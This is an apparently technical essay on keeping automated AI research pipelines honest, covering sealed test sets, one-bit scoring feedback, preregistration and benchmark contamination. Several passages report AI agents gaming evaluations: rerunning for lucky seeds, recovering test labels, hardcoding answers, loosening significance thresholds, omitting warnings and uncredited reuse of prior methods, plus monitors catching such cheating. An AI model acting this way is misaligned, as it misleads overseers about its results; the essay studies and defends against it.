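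These figures assume that the models' errors are independent, which is unlikely when they all answer the same items and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the error that all candidates share from the error specific to each. The shared error moves every score equally, so it can't affect which candidate wins. If it makes up a fraction ρ of the noise variance, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In their experiments, roughly half of the noise in the candidates' measured gains was shared, which would reduce the 2.4 points to 1.7.

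Models in a real search also differ in quality, which makes selection worthwhile. If the true accuracies of the 20 models varied with a standard deviation of 1.26 points, as large as the noise, the winner's measured accuracy would on average be 3.3 points above the mean, and its true accuracy 1.7 points above. The agent is right to keep that model but wrong to report the score that selected it, because that score tends to overstate the model's accuracy.

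Hu and Tang measured the effect in small language models that improve their own instructions. At each step, a model writes four new versions of its instructions, tests them on a fixed set of questions, and keeps the best if it beats the current version. In the runs they had planned in advance, the final score on the fixed set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. When a newer model started from instructions that were already good, its score on a fixed set of 16 questions rose 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, while its accuracy on unseen questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

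Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the search had never used removed most of this error. This check took a tenth as many evaluations as the search and eliminated the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Confirming a gain of a few points would therefore take several hundred unseen questions.

### What pipelines do with the scores they can see

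Some automated pipelines use test scores to choose which experiment to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems that take a project from idea to finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that no model could have seen it in training.

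From each of 20 projects, they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then inverted only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that chose using only training and validation results would have made the same choices either way. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the inverted ones.

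| Candidate chosen | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, inverted | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

In both systems, the step that picks the winner receives the test results along with all the others, so neither system had to bypass any restriction to use them. In ordinary use nobody would notice, because candidates that do well in validation usually do well on the test too. The inversion is artificial and exaggerates how often test scores would change the choice, but it shows that both systems rely on them. A test score that has helped to pick the winner is too high for the same reason as the 82.4% above. The remedy is to withhold test scores from the step that picks the winner.

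In another experiment, Luo and colleagues asked the systems to choose four benchmarks from 20 versions of the puzzle, which ranged from easy to extreme and had random five-letter names. When The AI Scientist v2 was given only the names, 18.0% of its choices were easy, close to the 20% expected from an even spread over the five difficulty levels. When it was also given the best previous score on each benchmark, the share of easy choices rose to 47.1%. It is unclear whether the system chose them to make its results look better, since a high previous score is also harder to beat. Only about a third of its research plans named any benchmarks.

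Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four benchmarks on the list, regardless of how the list was ordered. It did so about as often when it was given the previous scores (82.4%) as when it wasn't (79.6%). Hiding those scores would therefore have helped only with the other system. Choosing the benchmarks before the search begins, or drawing them at random, works for both systems.

Luo and colleagues used each system's default language models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini replaced the discontinued Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing The AI Scientist v2's code. Those models are now well out of date, but newer ones also select among results. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (*Inference After Coding Agents*, 2026) gave coding agents simulated data containing no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test fixed in advance would come out significant 5% of the time. Claude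 Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%.

Given the data from a well-known minimum-wage study and asked for the most statistically compelling result, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the numbers looked favourable. This was more or less what it had been asked to do, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 settled on the same analysis each time.

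In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two agents shifted their estimates only slightly when researchers told them to look among defensible analyses for the result closest to a given hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates, which the instruction favoured, rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, which is within the noise. The first agent mostly changed its verdicts rather than its estimates, in one run by loosening its own threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. These results probably differ from those of Gunsilius and colleagues because these agents had a fixed hypothesis, while theirs could choose what to look for. If so, fixing the claim removes much of the room for selection, but someone also has to fix the rule for deciding whether the claim has passed.

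Of the newer tests, the one in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) is closest to an automated machine learning pipeline. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) wrote programs to recognise which verses of the Quran someone had recited, working from error-prone transcripts. In the first study, the agents improved their programs using the same recordings that determined the final score. Codex's programs had an average error score of 0.007 and Claude's 0.078, where a blank program scores 2. But each Codex program contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers typed in as literal answers, while the Claude programs contained none.

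For a second study, planned in advance, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a held-out test set, told the agents about it, stopped showing them the right answers to items they had failed, and isolated the runs from one another. The programs no longer contained typed-in answers, but because the researchers made all four changes at once, it is unclear which was responsible. On unseen recordings, Codex's programs were better than Claude's at identifying and dividing the verses, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121. The memorised answers had been added to a good general method, and the original score combined the effects of both.

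### Separate data for searching, choosing and confirming

The physicists' hidden signal box suits an automated pipeline better than the hidden offset. A search agent can freely use one set of examples while another stays hidden, just as the E791 physicists could freely use the data outside their box.

The search usually ends with several strong candidates. With only two sets, picking one by its score on the closed data brings back the selection effect on a smaller scale. The top scorer among five equally good models, tested on 1,000 fresh items, still looks about 1.5 points too good if their errors are independent. An unbiased final score has to come from data that played no part in any choice, so picking the finalist requires a separate selection set.

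| Data | Who sees the scores | What the scores decide |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set | The search agent, after every experiment | What to try next |
| Selection set | The program managing the search, once the search has ended | Which candidate goes forward |
| Sealed test set | The key-holder, once, after the method is final | Whether the claim holds |

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) built this arrangement into a research agent that enters machine learning competitions. The system randomly splits the labelled examples once, giving 80% to the agents for training, 10% to the search and 10% to the final choice. The agents never score their own work; a separate program runs each candidate on the search examples and returns a score without revealing the labels. The final 10% stays hidden from the agents and the search until the search ends, and the result comes from the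 competition's own test set.

For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which the agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores. Across 30 competitions, its average rank was the 56.8th percentile of entrants after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72, so two more days gained nothing. The full system reached the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72. By these averages, the benefit was 15.0 and 19.7 points, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues give 13.0 and 18.4 in their text.

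Separating the search data from the selection data seems to have contributed little to this benefit. When the researchers picked the final candidate by its search score instead of its score on the hidden 10%, the results hardly changed. They conclude that noise, rather than memorised data, caused the trouble in earlier systems. Agents that make their own splits compare scores from different examples, so a candidate can win because of a lucky split. A bug in the scoring code that produces a perfect score can also misdirect the rest of the search. Most of the benefit probably came from scoring every candidate in the same way, outside the agents' control. The researchers add that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute.

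This is compatible with the large errors that Hu and Tang found, because a score can be much too high even when the choice is right. When 20 models are equally good, the winner's score is 2.4 points too high, but there was no better model to pick. Closed data mainly makes a pipeline's reported scores more accurate and does less to help it find better models. Hu and Tang also tried putting confirmation inside the search, by choosing each new version on half of the questions and keeping it only if it also won on the other half. These runs ended 1.6 points below ordinary ones in real accuracy, a difference within the noise, so confirming during the search showed no benefit and is better left until afterwards.

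Agents can't train on closed data, and dividing it into several sets makes each score less precise. At 80% accuracy, three sets of 1,000 items each have a standard error of 1.26 points, while a single set of 3,000 has 0.73. Guiding the search with too few questions can also limit its gains. When Hu and Tang enlarged the set that guided the search from 16 to 256 questions, the real gain on a question-sorting task rose by 10.5 points for one model and 6.4 for another, although on mathematics problems it didn't detectably rise. If labels are scarce, the selection set is the one to drop. The candidate with the best validation score can then go straight to the sealed test set, which the pipeline still needs.

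Pipelines don't always keep a separate test set. The main loop of *MAGNET* (2026), a system that builds specialised models, uses a single evaluation set to analyse errors, choose models and decide when to stop. Its developers warn that this risks overfitting and recommend reserving a separate set for final reporting where possible.

If a claim extends to other kinds of data, the sealed examples must include those kinds. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents improve training data, therefore pairs the task that provides feedback with an evaluation on different data, and keeps that evaluation hidden throughout the search.

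### Freezing the method before opening the data

A sealed test set protects the result only if nobody changes the method after seeing the score. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Auto Research for Materials* how a pipeline can enforce this. Their agents made 701 attempts to improve programs that predict ten properties of materials. Separate searches changed the input features, the model, the way the program represents a material, or the training data. During each search, the agents saw only an average score over five splits of the training data.

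When the searches ended, the system froze the winning code from each one and recorded its SHA-256 hash, which would reveal any later change to the code. It then scored the frozen programs once on the held-out data. For nine of the ten properties, the change that had looked best during the search was still the best of those tested. The exception was a property with only 128 held-out cases, where the original program did slightly better than the changed one, possibly by chance. Across the tasks that used crystal structure, a new representation had appeared to improve predictions by 1.4% during the search, but it made them 3.0% worse on the held-out data.

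Researchers need to freeze the scoring program much earlier, before the search starts. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) gave a coding agent written instructions, one script it could edit, a scoring program it could not edit, and a log of every attempt. The agent had to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area into one better forecast. Three independent searches ran 661 experiments on data up to 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had finished, so the agents had no test file to find.

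During the search, the three winning methods cut the typical error by 14%, 49% and 19% compared with a simple average of the forecasters. On the later data, the first two cut it by about 5% and 19%, and the third increased it by 9%. With only 36 quarters to test on, neither gain was statistically significant, so the test gave better evidence of how much the search results had overstated the gains than of whether the first two methods work.

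Shin's agents also drifted from their written instructions, which told them to tune one particular method and not to combine it with others. As improvements became harder to find, all three searches moved toward new combinations, partly because the instructions also encouraged the agents to combine earlier near-misses and try radical ideas. The lock on the scoring program held, unlike the written restriction on methods, so restrictions should be ones a program can check wherever possible.

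The remaining decisions go into a written plan for the confirming run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for such plans.

The template is meant for studies of AI agents, but most of it also applies to research done by them. The researcher records the exact model versions, prompts and settings, the main outcome, the statistical test, the rule for interpreting it, and what to do with unusable responses. The researcher also records how many variants they tried beforehand, because that number affects how surprising a good result is.

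Vaccaro illustrates the need with a simulation that tests whether an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand sways language models' estimates. Across 2,430 reasonable ways of running the experiment, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so anyone free to choose among them after seeing the results could report an effect in either direction.

For an automated pipeline, the plan starts with the claim, stated as precisely as in the PGR example earlier, and adds the rules for running the test. With invented details, those might read:

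> The candidate is the method with the highest selection-set score among the ten with the best validation scores when the search budget runs out. We attach the hashes of the candidate's code, the scoring code and the sealed data. If a training run crashes, we restart it once with the same seed. A second crash counts as a PGR of 0. The search tried 412 methods. If the claim fails, no other candidate may use this test set.

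The last rule matters because a pipeline that can submit its next-best candidate each time one fails is using the sealed data to search.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, lists registering the main comparison in advance and disclosing every test attempted among the steps that current systems most often omit. Relying on the pipeline's own write-up for the disclosure is risky. In an experiment described in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a coding agent's report dropped a warning that the same validation set was used for both model selection and final evaluation, and all three AI auditors missed the omission.

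### Whether a plan restricts exploration

The main objection to preregistration is that unplanned exploration produces many of the best discoveries. Gunsilius and colleagues raise a similar objection for coding agents, that specifying the whole analysis in advance would prevent the selection they found but would also limit the flexibility that makes the agents useful.

That is a good argument against planning the search, but a much weaker one against planning the confirming run, because the pipeline can explore freely until the plan is written. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) leaves the search open-ended and tests the frozen results once afterwards, instead of limiting what the agent can learn from each score. Vaccaro similarly replies that researchers may explore as they like if they label the results as exploratory, and that a surprising result becomes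 more credible when a planned follow-up confirms it. Plans can also branch, as long as the researcher writes the rule for each branch beforehand, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%.

Vaccaro also considers the worry that researchers will explore widely and then register only the version that worked. The registration is worthless if the confirming run reuses the data used to pick that version. With sealed data, exploring first and then registering the winner is how the pipeline is meant to work.

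Not every exploratory finding can be confirmed, because each confirmation uses up closed data. A pipeline that produces fifty promising methods a week will run out of fresh test examples long before it runs out of methods to test, so someone has to decide which findings are worth confirming and label the rest as exploratory.

Where fresh data doesn't exist, Gunsilius and colleagues offer another way to keep the flexibility. They reset the agent and rerun it many times on random portions of the data, counting how often it picks the same analysis. They then calculate

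λ = (how often it picks the analysis when the result looks at least as favourable) / (how often it picks it overall)

and multiply the reported p-value by λ. If the agent is twice as likely to choose an analysis when the numbers flatter it, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%, though it requires the agent's habits of selection to be stable.

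Economists have good reason to want such a method because they can't repeat the history of the minimum wage to get new data. In machine learning, collecting new data is usually the better choice. Anthropic's search cost about $18,000, so rerunning it fifty times would cost about $900,000. Labelling a few thousand new chat comparisons would almost certainly cost less.

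## Limiting what repeated scoring gives away

Each score that a server returns reveals a little about the hidden data. A search agent uses that score to choose its next experiment, whose score reveals a little more. This adaptive reuse can inflate results far more than picking the highest score from a fixed list of models.

A sealed test set corrects the final score, but only for one use. Some pipelines have too few labelled examples to set any aside, and others need to test several claims on the same sealed set. Both kinds of pipeline have to limit how much each score reveals about the data behind it.

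### How scores leak

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine learning contests, gives an extreme example. Suppose a contest has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and a contestant who knows nothing about them submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. Each list scores 50%, give or take about 0.8 points. The contestant keeps the 500 or so lists that scored above 50% and takes a majority vote among them on each item. Each of these lists agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their slight advantages. By a rough calculation, the combined list scores about 61%, while the best single list scores only about 52.6%. Either would get about 50% on new items.

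With k submissions and n items, the excess from this trick is proportional to √(k/n). The trick works even if the server rounds scores to the nearest 1.6 points, which is twice the random variation in a single list's score.

An analyst can also get an inflated score without trying to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. Their simulated analyst looked for features that were correlated with the label in the training data, checked each one on the held-out data, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest that passed. The classifier's true accuracy was 50%, but it scored over 63% on the held-out data because the analyst had also used that data to choose the features.

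Both papers propose telling the analyst less. In Thresholdout, the method of Dwork and colleagues, the server compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering. In the simulation, this prevented the false 63%, and when 20 of the features were informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. Thresholdout would not have suited Anthropic's weak-to-strong task, because the agents had no correct training labels and therefore no training score to compare.

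The Ladder, a simpler method, publishes a new score only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The guaranteed limit on its error hardly grows with the number of submissions. When Blum and Hardt used it to rescore 1,785 submissions from a contest on the competition website Kaggle, the rankings barely changed. This test can't show whether the contestants would have done as well with less feedback, because they had seen the ordinary scores when they prepared their entries.

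### One bit per experiment

Bertran and colleagues tested that question on AI agents, and cut the feedback further. Their version of the Ladder works like this:

1. Before the run, the researchers fix the maximum number of queries and the maximum number of improvements. They used 50 and 7.
2. The agent trains a model and submits it.
3. The server scores the model on the hidden validation set. If it beats the best model so far, the server keeps it and answers "improved". Otherwise the answer is "not improved". The first model always counts as an improvement.
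4. The run ends when it reaches either limit.

The agent receives only a yes or no for each query, not a score. Dwork and colleagues had already described a similar scheme, with separate limits on the total number of queries and the number of positive answers.

The guarantee comes from counting. The agent's training data and random seeds have nothing to do with the validation set, so the server's answers are its only source of information about that set. Given the same answers, it would always submit the same models. The model that produces the j-th improvement therefore depends only on when the improvements occurred. The first one always comes at query 1, and the other j − 1 fall somewhere among the remaining 49 queries, so the number of possible models is

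N_j = C(49, j − 1)

where C(49, j − 1) is the number of ways to choose j − 1 queries out of 49. With unlimited computing power, someone could have trained all of these models before opening the validation set. None of them would have been fitted to it, so the usual margin of error for a fixed model applies to each, once widened to cover them all together:

margin_j = √(ln(2N_j / δ_j) / 2n)

Here n is the number of validation items and δ_j is the accepted chance that the margin fails at the j-th improvement. Bertran and colleagues split a 5% total chance of failure equally among the seven improvements, so δ_j is about 0.007. With 5,000 items, the first margin is √(ln(280)/10,000), or 2.4 points. The seventh is √(ln(280 × 13,983,816)/10,000), or 4.7 points.

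| Improvement | Possible models | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

If the seventh model scores 85%, its true accuracy is between 80.3% and 89.7%, with 95% confidence that all seven margins hold at once.

Most of the benefit comes from hiding the score. A full score on 5,000 items can take 5,001 values. If the server had returned the full score for each of the 50 queries, the guaranteed margin, by the same counting, would be about 21 points. With one-bit answers and no limit on the number of improvements, the margin would be 6.1 points.

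A more careful calculation gives tighter margins for highly accurate classifiers, because scores near 100% vary less by chance. For one model that scored 94% on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the interval shrank from 4.7 points either way to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. Bertran and colleagues observed even smaller differences between validation scores and scores on separate held-out data, from 0.0 to 1.9 points on the five classification tasks.

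Bertran and colleagues ran Claude Opus agents on eight datasets, covering census records, gene expression, film reviews, photographs, image generation, language modelling and human preferences between chat replies. On each dataset, three runs received full scores and three received one-bit answers. On all eight, the one-bit agents did as well as the others on held-out data, or slightly better. The researchers suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough that a yes or no was sufficient. A search that depends on weighing many small gains might do worse with one-bit answers.

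The agents with full scores didn't visibly overfit either. So on these tasks, the models built with one-bit feedback were as good as those built with full scores, and they came with a guarantee about their accuracy that full scores could not have provided.

### What the guarantee assumes

The margin holds whatever strategy the agent follows, because the number of possible models stays the same even if the agent picks lucky seeds or deliberately tries to work out the labels. But the guarantee depends on conditions that the person running the pipeline has to check.

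The validation items must be independent samples from the population that the claim is about. Ten rewordings of one question provide little more information than one, so counting them as ten makes the margin too narrow. The guarantee also covers only that population, so it would not have predicted how much less Anthropic's best method achieved on code than on chat data.

The agent must have no other knowledge of the validation set. A language model that saw the items in its original training, or an agent that downloads a model trained on them, has information that never passed through the server. For this reason Bertran and colleagues made their agents train from scratch on ImageNet. They acknowledge that their results can't fully rule out memorised data, and that items collected after the model's training would be a better test. (Contamination of this kind needs safeguards of its own.)

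The researchers must also fix both limits before the run. If someone looks at the finished run and then chooses the limits that give the narrowest margin, that margin is invalid.

Agents that share their findings should also share one budget of queries and improvements. *The Ladder* assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if a contestant has several, the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Agents that read one another's results are like one contestant with several accounts. If nine such agents each had 50 queries and 7 improvements, the margin with 5,000 items would be about 12 points. If they shared one running best, with 450 queries and 7 improvements between them, the margin would be 6.0 points.

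### Unlimited scoring in the Anthropic study

With unlimited access to full PGR scores, some of Anthropic's agents picked lucky seeds or recovered test labels. Wen and colleagues found that only a very tight cap, around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work, suppressed this. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and kept doing the same things. When it announced the study, Anthropic said it had detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up.

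This seems to conflict with the results of Bertran and colleagues, whose agents also received full scores, sometimes for several hundred experiments, but did not overfit. Several differences could explain the conflict.

The agents' instructions may affect how far validation results exceed held-out results. Bertran and colleagues used a neutral prompt, telling the agents to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them. In a separate stress test, they told the agents to maximise validation accuracy at all costs and let them open the validation examples. For 38 of 102 improvements in that test, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. On several tasks the researchers had also shrunk the validation set or added wrong labels, so the test can't isolate the effect of the wording. Access to the validation examples probably mattered more, since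 the agents cheated by training on them.

The type of task seems more important. Bertran and colleagues supplied plenty of correctly labelled training data, up to 1.28 million photographs for ImageNet, and an agent could reliably raise its score by training a better model. In the weak-to-strong task, agents could learn about the correct answers only from the weak teacher's faulty labels and the scoring server, so each score was much more useful to them.

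The PGR also magnifies chance errors in the score. If the weak teacher and the fully supervised model are 20 points apart, a score that is 2.4 points too high by chance adds 0.12 to the PGR.

Finally, Wen and colleagues reported what the agents did, whereas Bertran and colleagues measured how far validation scores exceeded held-out scores. An agent could pick lucky seeds throughout a run and barely change that gap. If 100 models all have a true accuracy of 94%, the best score among them on 5,000 items will be only about 0.8 points too high. The lack of overfitting on the eight datasets therefore shows only that the agents gained little from picking lucky seeds, if they did so.

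So the findings don't conflict, but neither study tried one-bit feedback on a task where the agents had no correct labels, which is where it would be most useful.

Even a few precise scores can give away a lot of information, which helps explain why the caps had to be so tight. A full score on 5,000 items can carry up to about 12 bits, so ten scores can carry about 120. The replies in an entire one-bit run, with its 50 queries and 7 improvements, can carry about 24 bits.

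### Lucky reruns

Anthropic's follow-up study blocked one of these routes. Chen and colleagues had agents submit a trained model rather than a list of answers, and never showed them the test examples. A separate program scored each model and returned full results on the benchmarks that guided the search. An AI monitor then checked the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

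Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its task, and none became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents' written reasoning still tends to reveal it, but warns that future models' reasoning may not.

Lucky reruns would still count as improvements under one-bit feedback. If an agent submits the same method 50 times with different seeds, chance alone produces on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50, or about 4.5, improvements. The guarantee still holds, but the reruns use up most of the seven improvements and leave few for real progress.

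The Ladder's margin would help here. Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the margin automatically, by requiring a new model to beat the old one by at least one standard error of the difference between them. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of 5,000 items. The standard error is then about 0.45 points, and the server would answer "not improved" to any smaller gain. This test is lenient, since an equally good model would pass by luck about 15% of the time. A stricter test would block more reruns but also reject more real small improvements. Either test can be added to the one-bit mechanism without weakening its guarantee, because the server still answers only yes or no.

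### Choosing a query budget

The budget should follow from the smallest difference that the claim has to establish. Rearranging the formula gives the number of items needed:

n = ln(2N / δ) / (2 × margin²)

where N and δ are the values for the last improvement allowed. With 50 queries and 7 improvements, a margin of 4.7 points takes 5,000 items, a margin of 2 points takes about 28,000, and a margin of 1 point takes about 110,000. For a PGR, the margin has to be divided by the gap between the teacher and the fully supervised model. If the gap is 20 points, 5,000 items guarantee the PGR only to within 0.24, and establishing a difference of 0.10 would take at least 28,000.

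Extra queries are cheap compared with extra improvements. With 5,000 items, the margin changes as follows:

| Queries | Improvements | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 7 | 5.1 |
| 500 | 7 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 14 | 5.7 |

It therefore makes sense to allow many queries but strictly limit the number of improvements. Too low a limit would end the search early, so a few trial runs on other data can show how many improvements a typical search needs.

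A sealed test set still needs fewer labels than one-bit feedback to give a precise final number. Used once, 5,000 sealed items give a margin of 1.9 points. Matching that through one-bit feedback alone would take about 30,000 validation items. Where there are enough labels for both, the sealed set should supply the reported result. One-bit feedback during the search is then a second safeguard, and it did not reduce performance on the eight datasets. The agent can still find bugs from its training logs and its results on the training data.

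The same arithmetic allows a sealed set to serve for several claims. The example plan given earlier allowed one attempt and barred any other candidate if the claim failed. Another plan might allow up to 20 finished claims, with the key-holder answering only "pass" or "fail" and closing the set after the third pass. Those answers could lead the pipeline to at most 1,350 different models, so with 5,000 items the margin is

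√(ln(2 × 1,350 / 0.05) / 10,000) ≈ 3.3 points

To establish that a method's true accuracy is above 80%, the key-holder would have to require a score above 83.3%. Researchers have to set this threshold before the first claim. If they add a second attempt after the first fails, they can't keep the original margin.

The key-holder should not let a pipeline submit a batch of candidates and learn which one scored highest. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. Because the test score also decided the medals, some of that gain was probably luck.

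### When to retire a test set

A sealed set must be retired when its budget runs out, even if the last claim failed and another promising one is waiting. It must be retired earlier if the search agent, or anyone advising it, sees the labels or the results on individual items, because the budget then no longer accounts for everything they know about the set.

A test set can also become a validation set without any leak, if researchers use its scores to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues hid a benchmark from their agents, then used the scores on it to choose which of the leading methods to test further. After that, they treated the benchmark as a validation set and used simulated conversations that had played no part in any choice for the final test.

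The stable rankings on ImageNet show that age alone is a poor reason to retire a test set. Bertran and colleagues also cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle contests that found little overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest an explanation. If researchers use a test set only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best, they are in effect already following the Ladder. An automated pipeline that reruns the same method until it gets a lucky score isn't following the Ladder, so we can't assume it will overfit as little as human researchers have.

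Where the record of past queries is incomplete, a fresh sample can show whether a set has worn out. Suppose the pipeline's best model gets 80% on 5,000 old items. On 5,000 new ones, chance alone would rarely change that by more than 1.6 points. A larger drop could mean that the pipeline has fitted the old items, but it could also mean that the new ones are harder, as happened with ImageNet. To tell these apart, the key-holder can score a second model that nobody developed with feedback from the old set. If both models drop equally, the new items are harder. If only the pipeline's model drops, the old set is spent. (Bertran and colleagues look for the same problem by checking whether a fresh agent can reproduce the result from a short description.)

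A spent test set can still serve as a validation set for the next search, provided that new sealed items take its place.

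## Testing with unseen and planted answers when benchmarks leak

Limits on scoring don't help if the agent learned the answers elsewhere. Physicists don't have this problem, since nobody could have known beforehand what the Fermilab ring would show. A language model, however, may have read the test questions, their answers or the winning method in training. This is called contamination, and the term also covers answers the model can find during the work, such as in a paper it can download. Blinding can't fix this, because the key-holder can't withhold answers the model already knows.

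Memorized test answers inflate a model's score. In a research pipeline, it matters more that a model can present a memorized method as a discovery, because the main claim in the resulting paper is usually that something new was found.

### How long an answer stays unknown

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI models could come up with a method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model by having it teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Its inventors published it in January 2026. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access, and asked them for a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

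Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and at similar running times it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to, so hiding one paper from a model doesn't ensure that its other ideas are new. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs to get lucky scores. Their write-ups described the new mechanisms at length and barely acknowledged the earlier work, although the models' reasoning showed that they had drawn on it.

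Before Epoch AI finished its report, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO as its source, but it had searched the starting code for that name, and Owen and Bye attributed most of its score to memory. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the paper's score, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper.

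The answer stayed unknown to new models for less than nine months, so Astra's score can't count as evidence that it can invent methods. A low score from a model that knows the answer is still informative. Fable 5.1 had the right idea but couldn't make it work.

After a pipeline's model is upgraded, a previously unseen test may no longer be unseen. The record of each test should therefore give the exact model version and the date the answer became public, and the key-holder should check both again after every upgrade.

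### What each remedy fails to hide

The simplest remedy is to test on data newer than the model. Developers usually state when a model's training data end, and the key-holder can check by asking the model about dated world events. However, an agent that can search the web can still find new data, and the new data may be harder or easier than the old, as the new ImageNet photographs were. New data also tend to resemble older material the model knows. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and cut them off from the internet because agents in its earlier experiments had perhaps relied too much on other people's code. Some models did far better than others, but none found a fundamentally new method, and every successful technique resembled something already published.

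The answer to an unpublished research question stays hidden until the researchers share it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data has drifted from its training data.

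Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented GPUs and full web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They gave the agent's personas paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and its detector paper 1 ("strong reject"). The agents had done all the engineering and started from ideas much like the researchers' own, but abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. On the detector question, the agent ruled out six approaches in the first fourteen hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed at the same question in much the same way.

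This design can't hide the related literature, and the reviewer of the detector paper complained that the paper added little to published work. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues accepted unblinded review because anonymous review has its own problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit dozens of machine-written papers and announce only the acceptances. The two rejections are probably sound, since both reviewers were confident and gave specific reasons, but two papers are too few to estimate how often such agents would succeed.

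The personas paper has since become public, so later models may train on it. The detector paper was still private, so the researchers withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs. Withholding them keeps the question usable for future tests, but it also prevents outsiders from fully checking the tests already done.

An invented task has no published answer for a model to remember. The shape puzzle of Luo and colleagues is an example, but they have released their code and data, and later models may train on both. If they do, a new rule would still be unknown to them, but they would know that every rule in the puzzle joins simple conditions with "and", such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth token is red". That leaves far fewer possibilities to consider. Success on an invented puzzle is also weak evidence that a pipeline can do real research.

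If the test material has to be real, researchers can replace the names in it with codes. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) gave Claude tables of 100 genes and asked it to rank the 20 best targets for cancer drugs using only the numbers in the tables. For each of four cancers, Claude ranked the genes once with their names and once with codes such as "Gene_088". KRAS, a gene well known in cancer research, came first for colorectal cancer when Claude could see its name and fifth when it couldn't. To justify ranking it first, Claude cited existing drugs that the table didn't mention.

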